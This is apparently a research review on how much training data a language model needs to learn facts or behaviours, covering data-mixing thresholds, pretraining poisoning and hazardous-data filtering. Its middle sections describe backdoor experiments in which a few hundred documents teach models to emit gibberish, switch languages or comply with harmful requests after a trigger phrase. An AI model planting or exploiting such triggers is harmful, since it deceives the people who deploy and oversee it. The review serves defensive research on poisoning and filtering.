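When knowledge is written out in text, a model also gets a lot of credit for learning part of it. A model that has learned half the steps of a laboratory protocol predicts those steps better, so its loss falls. But half a protocol may be useless in a laboratory, so a test that counts only complete, working protocols could show no progress while the model is learning steadily. Conclusions that take many steps of reasoning would be harder to learn when the training data gives only the result.

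Behaviours that combine abilities the model already has should need the least training signal. Clarke and colleagues' model could already write German and recognise the name Michael, so training only had to connect the two, and the name was a direct hint.

The theorems in this section mostly concern random inputs and learners that start with random weights. Defilippis and colleagues expect many of the thresholds to hold for other kinds of data, but their proofs assume normally distributed inputs and a number of dimensions that grows without limit. A pretrained model doesn't start from a random direction. With an information exponent of 4, a starting overlap with the target direction of 0.1 instead of 0.01 makes the initial pull toward it 1,000 times as strong.

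Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a two-layer network that already encodes a small set of directions that includes the right one. They prove that the number of examples the network needs depends on the size of that set, not on the total number of dimensions, d. If the network has narrowed 10,000 dimensions to 100, their formula gives about 100^1.5, or 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. By the same rough count, a learner without this information would need at least 10,000 examples, however much computing power it had.

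## Whether the number or the share of examples sets the threshold

Two experiments on language models seem to support opposite answers. In one, a model trained on each of 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times but learned almost none of them, because together they made up too small a share of its training data. In the other, 250 documents were enough to teach a behaviour to models of very different sizes, although the documents' share of the training data varied 22-fold.

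### Facts below a critical share

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented 320,000 people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They wrote these facts out in varied sentences, mixed them with web text and trained a model with 70 million weights on 32 billion tokens of the mixture. They then gave the model the beginning of a sentence about a person and checked whether it filled in the right fact. Guessing would be right about 0.4% of the time.

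| Biographies' share of the training data | Facts recalled (average of three runs) |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

All these runs had the same length, so a larger share also meant that each biography appeared more often. To separate the two, Gu and colleagues trained 16 times as long at a 20% share. Each biography then appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy stayed near chance. In the shorter run at 45%, the model learned most of the facts even though each biography appeared only about 420 times.

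The number of appearances mattered at high shares. When the biographies' share, r, was above about 40%, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to 1/r. Halving the share within this range doubled the training, so the model needed the same number of appearances either way. At lower shares the requirement grew much faster. At 25%, the model needed more than twice as much training as even an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares predicted. The inverse-square law fits neither range, since it predicts that total training grows as 1/r² at every share.

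Accuracy also jumped suddenly in larger models. With 1.28 million biographies, a model with 410 million weights stayed near chance up to a 30% share and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Gu and colleagues found similar jumps in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, though in much shorter runs with 10,000 to 20,000 biographies.

### Why a model with spare room ignores the facts

The biographies would have filled about a tenth of the capacity of the smallest of these models. Five random attributes contain about 46 bits per person, or about 15 million bits for 320,000 people. Gu and colleagues use an earlier estimate that models store about 2 bits per weight, so a model with 70 million weights could store about 140 million bits.

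Their explanation is that the same capacity lowered the loss more when the model used it for web text. They treat a fully trained model as one that divides a limited capacity M in whatever way gives the lowest average loss. Loss on web text usually follows a power law:

L(M) = C + A · M^(−α)

C is the loss that no model can avoid, and A and α are constants fitted to data. One more unit of capacity lowers the loss on web text by αA · M^(−α−1), which shrinks as M grows. Web text has a share of 1 − r, so average loss falls by (1 − r) · αA · M^(−α−1).

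For the biographies, each stored bit saves one bit of loss whenever its fact comes up. If a fact makes up a fraction p of the biographical data, the average saving is r · p. This doesn't shrink as the model stores more facts, because all of them are equally common. Storing biographies is therefore worthwhile only if

r · p > (1 − r) · αA · M^(−α−1).

When the left side of the inequality is smaller, the model does best by using all its capacity for web text. Once the left side is larger, extra capacity goes to biographies until the model has stored them all, which is why accuracy jumps. Training length does not appear in the inequality, so in this theory more repetition cannot help a model below the critical share.

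For small r, the critical share is proportional to 1/(p · M^(α+1)). The critical frequency of a single fact in the whole training data, f = r · p, is then

f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1).

Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies of widely varying frequency, recording for each model size the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80%. This threshold frequency fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 1.15, so a model ten times larger can learn facts 14 times rarer. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.28, based on how fast loss on web text fell with model size. In several families of released models, including Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, larger models also knew facts about less popular subjects, roughly following a power law. Popularity here means Wikipedia page views, which are only a rough guide to how often a subject appears in training data.

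Discarding facts can therefore also make a model learn more of them. The model with 410 million weights learned nothing from 1.28 million biographies when they made up 20% of its training data. When Gu and colleagues discarded half of the biographies and repeated the rest to keep the share at 20%, accuracy rose to 37%. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies, accuracy was only 1%, because each biography was again too rare. Ordinary data filtering doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't repeat the documents that the filter misses.

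Learning a rule can also have a threshold. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked calculations of the slope between two random points. They mixed this collection with other web text, and accuracy on new slope problems again jumped when the collection's share of the training data or the model's size passed a critical value. At a 40% share, the model solved 60% of new problems. A typical run at that share included under 4% of the possible problems (fewer than 3.5 million of 99 million), so the model must have learned a procedure.

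In a second task, finding the largest of 30 numbers, the smallest model reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples. These examples made up about 0.01% of its training text, roughly 1/3,000 of the critical share for the biographies. A rule can evidently have a far lower critical share than a large collection of facts. The results from these two tasks don't show whether the number or the share of examples sets the threshold, because a higher share probably also meant more examples.

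### A behaviour that 250 documents teach

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied a much narrower behaviour: writing gibberish after a trigger phrase and behaving normally otherwise. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power. This meant 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. In each run, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the behaviour at random through the training data. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

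The measure of success was perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, none of the models learned the behaviour. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Models of different sizes also learned the behaviour after seeing similar numbers of documents.

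Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point and varied the share of German-switching examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended almost entirely on how many of these examples the model had seen.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and added between 1,000 and 100,000 ordinary examples. The number of triggered examples needed hardly changed. In the formula they fitted to the results, this number grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises it by only about three. They warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

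The number of examples needed depends on the training setup as well as the behaviour. When Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20 as they raised the learning rate 16-fold. In Pythia, packing many triggered examples into the same batch raised the number needed. They suggest that a model has to take a certain number of separate gradient steps on the behaviour, and packed batches give fewer steps for the same number of examples. The effect appeared only when triggered examples were far denser than a stray document would be in a web corpus. Gu and colleagues reached a compatible result with biographies. Doubling or halving the batch size made little difference as long as each biography kept the same frequency per token.

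The behaviours also faded with further training. Pythia's switching to German declined slowly over at least 1,700 steps on clean text, at a rate that depended on how the triggered examples had been spread out. Llama's compliance with triggered requests fell to nearly zero after 100,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. A model's behaviour therefore depends on its later training as well as on the number of triggered examples it has seen.

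### The conflict with the inverse-square law

If all other text acted as contradicting data, a model would learn the signal once the number of signal examples multiplied by their share of the training data passed a fixed value. That share was about 22 times lower in the largest model's run than in the smallest model's standard run, so the largest model would need about 22 times as many examples. If 250 documents were just enough for the smallest model, the largest would need about 5,400.

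This slightly overstates the conflict, because adding documents to a corpus of fixed size also raises their share. In the largest model's 260 billion tokens, the product of count and share would reach the required value at about 1,200 documents, which is √22 (about 4.7) times the original count. But the observed threshold lay between 100 and 250 documents in every run, so it rose by at most a factor of 2.5.

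Larger models may also learn from fewer examples, which could hide some of the increase. The fine-tuning experiments avoid this problem by keeping the model the same. A 100-fold larger dataset should raise the required number of examples tenfold under the inverse-square law, and 100-fold if only the share mattered. For the switch to German, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed, at every dataset size, between 50 and 90 examples to exceed 80% success.

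### Which data acts as noise

One explanation is that nearly all the other text was irrelevant to the behaviour. A news article without the trigger phrase gives the model no evidence about what follows that phrase. Among inputs that do contain the trigger, no other examples contradicted the consistent ones, so their margin was close to 1 whatever their share of the corpus. The theory therefore predicts that the number of examples needed stays constant, as it did for correctly labelled virus questions in a corpus about other things. Rolnick and colleagues' finding that image classifiers ignored randomly labelled white noise is also consistent with this explanation.

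Souly and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly, and the design of their Llama experiment makes it harder to judge. For every harmful request with a trigger, the dataset contained one without a trigger that the model was to refuse. These refusals were the data closest to contradicting the behaviour, but there were always as many of them as triggered examples, and only the unrelated data grew 100-fold.

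A small amount of opposing data can greatly weaken a learned behaviour. Souly and colleagues also took GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had learned to switch to German when triggered and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples were enough to cut the trigger's success rate to below 30%. Removing a behaviour from Llama with unrelated examples took about 100,000. The models and behaviours differed, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap is very large.

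In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) created the opposite situation, in which all the other data contradicted the false statements. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on text that contained only true and false versions of the same facts, such as Paris or Marseille being the capital of France.

| False share of the statements | How often the models gave the false answer |
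|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, at most about 64% |

Here the share of false statements had a large effect, as the theory predicts for contradicting data. The models also gave false answers less often than the training frequencies would suggest. At a 50% share, they gave the false answer in less than a third of cases, probably because they had already learned the true one. Each run used the same total amount of text, so more false statements also meant fewer true ones, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of their number from the effect of their share. A better test would keep the number of false statements fixed and add true statements in one run and unrelated text in another.

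Unrelated text can still weaken a signal somewhat, though. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted up to 256 copies each of book passages, biographies and test questions into web text, after removing matching documents from it. Two models with 8 billion weights were trained with the same inserted texts, one on 100 billion tokens and the other on 500 billion. The model with the larger corpus memorised the inserted texts less well on nearly all measures, although it had seen just as many copies and little of the extra text can have contradicted them.

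Forgetting probably explains much of this. In the larger corpus, the copies were on average five times as far apart. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, a model with a billion weights had not retained them by the end. When they inserted the texts only in the last quarter, the model remembered more than when they spread them over the whole run. Training on unrelated text therefore seems to gradually erase memorised text, even though it doesn't contradict it.

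So the first explanation is partly right. Contradicting data weakens a signal much more effectively than unrelated data does, but enough unrelated data still weakens it. However, Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean examples of the same kind as the consistent ones can strengthen a weak signal.

### One rule against 1.6 million facts

The two experiments also differed in how much the model had to learn. The biographies contained 1.6 million separate facts, and knowing one person's birthplace doesn't help with anyone else's. All 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents taught the same rule, which a few hundred bits can probably describe. For a fairer comparison, the table shows how often each item appeared, calculated from the sizes of the runs and counting a biography or a rule as one item.

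| Item to learn | Weights in the model | Appearances | Tokens per appearance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One biography, 20% share | 70 million | 3,000 | 170 million | Not learned |
| One biography, 45% share | 70 million | 420 | 76 million | 58% of facts learned |
| Gibberish rule | 600 million | 100 | 120 million | Not learned |
| Gibberish rule | 600 million | 250 | 48 million | Learned |
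| Gibberish rule | 13 billion | 250 | 1 billion | Learned |

The trigger documents made up a tiny share of the smallest model's corpus, but the rule still appeared more than three times as often as each biography did at a 20% share, because that share was divided among 320,000 people. Gu and colleagues tested this part of the explanation by discarding half of the biographies while holding their total share constant, and the model learned the remaining half.

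The rule appeared about a sixth as often in the training of the 13-billion-weight model as a biography had in the failed run, but the model was 186 times as large as the one in that run. Based on the exponent Gu and colleagues measured, the critical frequency should be about 400 times lower at that size, so the rule was easily common enough.

The same law helps explain why the count looked constant. If a model is ten times as large, the critical frequency falls 14-fold. If its training data is also ten times as large, the number of appearances needed falls by only about 30% (to 10/14 of the original). Souly and colleagues increased model size and data together in their main experiment, so a threshold based on frequency would have looked almost like a constant count. This is an inference from two separate sets of experiments, and neither group tested it.

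It also can't be the whole explanation. Souly and colleagues trained models of the same size on half and on twice the usual data, so a fixed critical frequency would have required four times as many documents in the larger corpus. The threshold was between 100 and 250 documents in both. And if a trigger document is worth as much capacity as a biography, even 100 documents appeared at least roughly five times as often as the law requires for models of these sizes, yet the models failed to learn from them.

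The failure to learn from 100 documents was therefore probably not due to limited capacity. The theory describes fully trained models, and 100 appearances may have provided too few gradient steps. If so, a model learns an item only when the item appears often enough relative to other data to be worth storing, and enough times in total for training to store it. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that both conditions apply, since the model needed a roughly constant number of appearances above the critical share and could not learn below it.

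Adding unrelated text is therefore a weak way for a developer to keep a model from learning a narrow behaviour, especially if the model grows along with its data. It may work better at keeping a small model from learning a large body of rare facts, but making the model larger would undo much of that protection.

### How corruption affects everything else

A separate line of research measures how much corrupted data damages a model's general performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights on text with different corrupted shares ε. They compared each with a model trained on clean text for the same time. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

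Δ ≈ C · ε^a

The exponent a was usually not a whole number. It started near 1, then fell during training in small models and rose in larger ones.

A simple argument would predict an exponent of 2. Corrupting a small share ε of the examples shifts the model's weights by an amount proportional to ε. If the weights were otherwise at the minimum of the clean loss, this shift would raise that loss in proportion to the square of the shift, so doubling ε would quadruple the increase. Halder and colleagues attribute the departure from 2 to rare kinds of data that a model has only partly learned when training stops.

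They illustrate this with a simplified model in which each example concerns one of many features. If each feature has only a few clean examples, a single corrupted example can dominate that feature, so ε determines how many features go wrong. If each feature has many clean examples, they dilute the corruption in every feature. For one typical setting, the exponent is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so cutting the corrupted share 100-fold would reduce the damage tenfold where clean examples are scarce and 100-fold where they are plentiful.

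These results do not show how small a signal can teach an unwanted behaviour. Halder and colleagues used larger corrupted shares than studies of targeted behaviours do, and deliberately measured only the quality of predictions on clean text. A model can learn a triggered rule with almost no change in that quality. After one of Souly and colleagues' Pythia models learned to switch to German, its scores on eight standard tests stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. If damage to prediction quality were proportional to the corrupted share, a share of 0.00016% would do about 6,000 times less damage than a share of 1%.

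### Complex behaviours and larger models

Souly and colleagues say they tested a narrow subset of behaviours, and they leave open whether more complex ones need more data. None of these experiments taught a model a difficult new skill. The two pretraining behaviours were switching to German, which Pythia had already seen, and writing gibberish, which takes no skill. Complying with harmful requests is also mostly an inclination, since Llama already had enough knowledge to answer many of them.

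Repeating examples of a task doesn't necessarily teach a model the task either. Wei and colleagues found that models could memorise test questions after seeing very few copies, sometimes just one. On other questions from the same tests, these models mostly did no better than models that had seen no test questions, and sometimes did worse. When the researchers inserted rephrased biographies instead of exact copies, a model could answer new kinds of question about those people. A thousand varied documents on a subject may therefore teach a model more than a thousand copies of one document.

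It's also unclear how far the constant count extends. Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion weights and 260 billion training tokens, while developers now train on many trillions. Some models also receive far more text for their size. A model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens has about 1,900 tokens per weight, compared with at most 40 in Souly and colleagues' experiments. In its training data, 250 documents would be about 60 times rarer than in their largest run, without a larger model to compensate. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that the model would forget more between appearances of these documents, and Gu and colleagues' theory suggests that each item would be less worth storing.

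The behaviours would also have to survive later training. Souly and colleagues did not run the full training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, but in their smaller tests, further training removed most or all of the switching to German. They note that earlier studies disagree, and that some found behaviours that persisted, especially in larger models.

A threshold is harder to define for a broad capability such as virology, whether as a number or a share of examples. Virology includes facts that many documents repeat, others that appear once, and procedures for combining them. Gu and colleagues expect a varied subject to show a less obvious jump, because each fact or procedure has its own critical frequency. A model could then learn the most repeated parts of the subject and miss the rest, and neither group measured how much practical ability this partial knowledge would give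 it.

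## How much a model learns from what a data filter misses

Experiments with data filters come closer to the virology case because they test whether a model learns a whole subject. A filter scores each text for how likely it is to belong to the unwanted subject, and the developer removes every text that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold removes more of the forget data but also more harmless text. Recall is the share of the forget data that the filter removes, and precision is the share of the removed text that is forget data.

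Suppose a corpus of a trillion tokens contains 1% hazardous text, or 10 billion tokens. A filter with 98% recall leaves 200 million of them. At 1,000 tokens per document, that is 200,000 documents, or 800 times the 250 documents that taught Souly and colleagues' models to write gibberish after a trigger. If the filter's precision is 44%, it also removes 12.5 billion harmless tokens. The table compares this filter threshold with two others, using invented figures.

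| Threshold | Recall | Hazardous tokens left | Harmless tokens lost | Signal share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 1 billion | 2 billion | 0.1% |
| Medium | 98% | 200 million | 12.5 billion | 0.02% |
| Low | 99.9% | 10 million | 300 billion | 0.0014% |

The last hazardous documents are hard to remove without also discarding harmless ones, because they look most like ordinary text. In this example, cutting the signal count from 200 million tokens to 10 million means discarding nearly a third of the harmless corpus.

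### A keyword filter for hazardous biology

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their main filter removed the 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 scientific terms. In some runs, they used a small language model to review the flagged documents and put the apparently harmless ones back.

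The 98% catch rate that Shilov and colleagues cite is for the keyword list, which had a recall of 98.2% and a precision of 44.0% on a test set. Neither figure carries over directly to a web corpus. About 36% of the test documents were hazardous, and many of the others were biology papers or web pages that the list had already flagged. The published figures imply that the list flagged about 69% of the harmless test documents. If 1% of the real corpus was hazardous, the list's precision on that corpus was at most about 12%. Recall may differ too, because most of the hazardous test documents were scientific papers, or rewritten versions of them, from the same collection that supplied the keywords, and a forum post on the same subject might use none of those keywords.

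The filters still worked well by the available measures. In one test, the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers to a question about hazardous biology, without showing it the options together. The unfiltered model was right 36% of the time and the filtered models 24% to 27%, about the same as guessing. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 43% to between 34% and 37%. Average scores on general knowledge stayed within two points of the unfiltered model's. However, the unfiltered model scored only about 11 points above chance on the first test, so that test could easily miss a small amount of remaining knowledge.

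O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology papers to try to teach them the missing subject. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. The 200 million tokens left over in the example above might therefore not be enough to teach a model of this size the whole subject. But the comparison is rough, since fine-tuning used the same papers twice and a web corpus would contain more varied documents.

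In one experiment, researchers tested contradicting data as a defence by having another language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors in them and adding the results to the last stage of pretraining. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the papers taught the models enough about the style of biology to guess better on the tests, and that rewriting each paper separately did not produce a coherent false account. The second explanation would fit Krestnikov's finding that false answers compete with true ones mainly when they follow a common rule.

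### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is on the unwanted subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared this with filtering individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and were trained on educational web pages.

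The classifier judged each token from the text on both sides, since a word like "virus" can refer to an illness or a computer program. The experiments tested two ways of filtering. Masking let the model read medical tokens but did not train it to predict them. Removal also replaced those tokens in the text with a placeholder.

Medical text was widely scattered. About 77% of the documents contained some medical tokens, but the document classifier flagged only 18%, so at least 59% of all documents contained medical tokens and still passed the filter. In the flagged documents, only half of the tokens were medical. Rathi and Radford mention an earlier example of what a model can learn from such fragments. GPT-2's developers trained it on English pages, but a few of the pages quoted French phrases, and the model picked up some basic French.

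One study measured the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal.

These factors can be converted into model sizes, because computing power grows with the square of model size if developers increase the training data in proportion to the number of weights. By this measure, the document-filtered model with 1.8 billion weights predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million, and the model trained with token removal did about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million. The main comparison included no model that small and covered roughly a 900-fold range of computing power, so the 7,000-fold figure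 probably depends on extending the unfiltered models' curve beyond the data.

Loss is also an imperfect measure of medical ability, because a model that has never learned to produce medical words will predict medical text badly even if it understands some of the ideas. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When another language model graded free-form answers, the token-filtered models were correct roughly a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. One of them, for example, attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Document filtering reduced correctness less than token filtering did.

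Part of token filtering's advantage over document filtering may be that the text it misses is more fragmented. When a document filter misses a medical document, it leaves a disease, its symptoms and its treatment together. When a token filter misses a medical word, it has often hidden other words nearby, so the model has fewer facts to connect. A model could therefore learn very different amounts from two corpora with the same number of missed tokens.

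Filtering also has to start early to keep most of its benefit. In models with up to 521 million weights, leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made filtering about ten times less effective, even though all the later text was filtered.

### Wrong labels and strict thresholds

To find out how much classifier errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their best classifier's labels, so that training kept some tokens marked as medical and dropped some marked as harmless. The classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. If each label flips with probability r, the total error rate is

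1 − 0.89(1 − r) − 0.11r.

The first product counts correct labels that stayed correct, and the second counts wrong labels that a flip corrected. The table shows what this would do to a corpus in which 10% of tokens are medical, if the errors affect medical and other tokens equally.

| Labels flipped | Total error rate | Medical share of the remaining text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 19% | 2.5% |
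| 25% | 31% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |

Flipping one label in ten nearly doubles the signal share. Flipping half the labels makes the filter remove half the text at random, which halves the signal count but leaves the signal share the same as before filtering.

In the experiment, the compute slowdown fell as a power of the error rate. Each doubling of the error rate therefore divides the slowdown by the same factor, whether the rate goes from 11% to 22% or from 22% to 44%. The first few errors reduce the slowdown the most, and further errors make little difference to a filter that is already poor. Improving a good classifier therefore increases the slowdown more than the small gain in accuracy suggests.

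The flipped labels were uniform noise, whereas a real filter's errors depend on the input. A keyword list might catch nearly every research paper on a subject but miss most lecture transcripts. The missed transcripts could then cover the whole subject, which random misses of the same total size would not, even though overall recall is the same in both cases.

A developer with a poor classifier can lower the threshold for removing text and accept the loss of harmless text. Rathi and Radford tested this in models with up to 521 million weights, removing up to half of all tokens. Stricter filtering made every model worse at everything. But among models trained on strictly filtered text, the larger ones came closer to the ideal of knowing little medicine and much about everything else.

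Their explanation is that a strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but only part of the harmless text, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In the earlier example, the lowest threshold leaves 690 billion harmless tokens and 10 million hazardous ones. Most general knowledge appears many times in 690 billion tokens, so losing some copies has little effect.

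Filtering relies on large models learning more from less data, but the same ability could let them learn a hazardous subject from the text that the filter misses. The method works only if the filter leaves much more text than a model needs to learn the harmless subjects, and less than it needs to learn the hazardous one. There may be no filtering threshold that achieves this when the hazardous subject shares most of its text with a useful one.

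### Confining missed examples to removable weights

Another approach accepts that the filter will miss something and tries to control where in the network the model stores it. In gradient routing, the developer reserves some of the weights for the unwanted subject and deletes them after training. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking, which treats text in three ways:

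- Text with a forget label updates only the reserved weights.
- Text that is confidently harmless trains the rest of the network while the reserved weights are switched off.
- Unlabelled text, which includes whatever the classifier missed, updates all the weights as usual.

During training, once the reserved weights have specialised in a subject, the unlabelled examples of that subject that the filter missed mainly change those weights too, although nothing in the procedure forces them to. Researchers call this absorption. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

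Shilov and colleagues tested the method with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. Their main model had 64 million weights and trained on 1.2 billion tokens. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 other units for Spanish. They then varied the share of Spanish stories that had no label.

With ordinary filtering, the model learned Spanish quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through. Selective Gradient Masking was much better at limiting this. To compare the two methods, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish. From these models they got a curve relating the number of Spanish tokens to the loss on Spanish, which let them convert any model's loss into an equivalent number of tokens.

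When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of the second token count to the first leakage, and here it was about 0.7%. Ordinary filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, since everything that gets through trains the whole model. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, and in the largest it stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled.

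At a leakage of 0.7%, a model would learn about as much from the 200 million hazardous tokens in the earlier example as from 1.3 million. But Spanish and English are unusually easy to keep apart because they share few words, whereas virology shares most of its vocabulary and many of its facts with the rest of biology.

The measured gradient sizes only partly explain absorption. As expected, unlabelled Spanish changed the reserved weights much more than English did, but the two languages changed the rest of the network by similar amounts. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of those changes also matters.

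A test on Wikipedia was closer to real filtering. The researchers tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, using Wikipedia's own topic labels. A weak filter removed only biology articles, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much knowledge the model lost as the share of its training compute that was wasted. A figure of 95% means an unfiltered model would have reached the same loss with 5% of the compute, a 20-fold slowdown.

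| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | 10% gain |
| Strict filter | about 96% | 67% | 15% gain |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A filter that catches 99% of the unwanted data slows learning of the unwanted capability 100-fold, compared with 20-fold for one that catches 95%. The filtered models gained general knowledge because they spent the time saved on other articles. Selective Gradient Masking removed more biology than the strict filter and damaged related subjects less, though it still damaged them far more than the weak filter did. In the Spanish experiment, it showed no clear advantage in forgetting when the labels covered every Spanish story, so it is mainly useful when a filter is known to miss some of the unwanted data.

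In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method with more realistic data. They used a separate module, which a developer can switch off, for each of four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp). In one experiment, they hid half of the labels from a model with 400 million weights, so that a filter would miss half of the text on each subject.

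Each of the four subjects made up only about 0.25% of the corpus, and the filter missed half of that text, or about 10 million tokens per subject. The filtered model still reached a loss on these subjects that an unfiltered model would have reached with 85% of the compute. With modules, the figure was 60%. Part of the 85% comes from general language skill, which helps a model predict a virology paper even if it knows no virology. Still, a filter that catches half of the unwanted text evidently gives little protection.

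Filters can also make consistent errors. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to models with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning where the monitors have systematic blind spots.

### Whether larger models learn more from the leftovers

In two studies, filtering became more effective as models grew. Rathi and Radford found this in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using a classifier that let some medical text through at every model size. Roland and colleagues found the same in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, but their larger test is weaker evidence about missed text because they removed whole datasets, such as a collection of virology papers, instead of using a classifier. Some virology may have remained in their general web text, but they did not vary the amount.

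The researchers who report these gains also think the gains might not last. Rathi and Radford warn of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering becomes more effective as models grow to a certain size and then less effective, because a very capable model can work out a dangerous skill from a few missed examples. Shilov and colleagues point to Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of documents needed stays nearly constant as models grow, which would mean that larger models need more accurate filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists this as an open question.

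The two expectations conflict less than they seem to, because compute slowdown is relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. Suppose the loss on the unwanted subject falls as C^(−a) in unfiltered models and as C^(−b) in filtered ones, where C is the computing power used in training. Rathi and Radford found that b is smaller than a. An unfiltered model then matches the filtered one with an amount of compute proportional to C^(b/a), so the slowdown grows as

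C / C^(b/a) = C^(1 − b/a).

If b were half of a, using 100 times as much compute would increase the slowdown tenfold, so the filter would be more effective by this measure. But the model would also be more dangerous, because it would know as much about the unwanted subject as an unfiltered model trained with ten times as much compute as the one it matched before.

Roland and colleagues suggest that the gap grows because larger unfiltered models improve by learning the facts of a particular subject, which a filtered model can't get from other text. Small models, they think, mostly learn general features of language, which help with every subject, so filtering makes little difference to them.

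Their fine-tuning test gives some evidence about how well models learn from few examples. They trained each filtered model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject and measured how much of the unfiltered model's performance it recovered. Larger models recovered a smaller fraction, the opposite of what you would expect if they were dramatically better at learning from a small sample. However, the sample stayed the same size while larger unfiltered models had trained on more text about each subject, so the test could have missed a moderate improvement.

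Evidence on isolated facts suggests that larger models need stricter filtering. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) scored 38 language models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Accuracy rose with the number of weights and with how common the topic was in training data. These two factors explained 60% of the variation in accuracy among 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within individual families. A larger model could therefore know a topic as well as a smaller one, even if a filter had made the topic rarer in the larger model's training data.

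To estimate how much better filters would have to become, suppose a developer starts with a filter that has 98% recall, then increases the training data tenfold without changing the mixture.

| If the threshold depends on | What the developer has to hold steady | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|
| Signal count | The number of missed documents | 99.8% |
| Signal share, same model size | The missed documents' share of the corpus | 98% |
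| Signal share, model ten times larger | The missed share relative to what the model can learn | about 99.86% |

The last row uses Gu and colleagues' estimate that a model ten times larger can learn facts that are 14 times rarer, so the filter's miss rate has to be 14 times lower. A whole subject may behave differently from individual facts. But whether learning depends on the number of missed examples or on their share of the training data, a developer who increases both data and model size tenfold probably needs a filter with a miss rate at least ten times lower.

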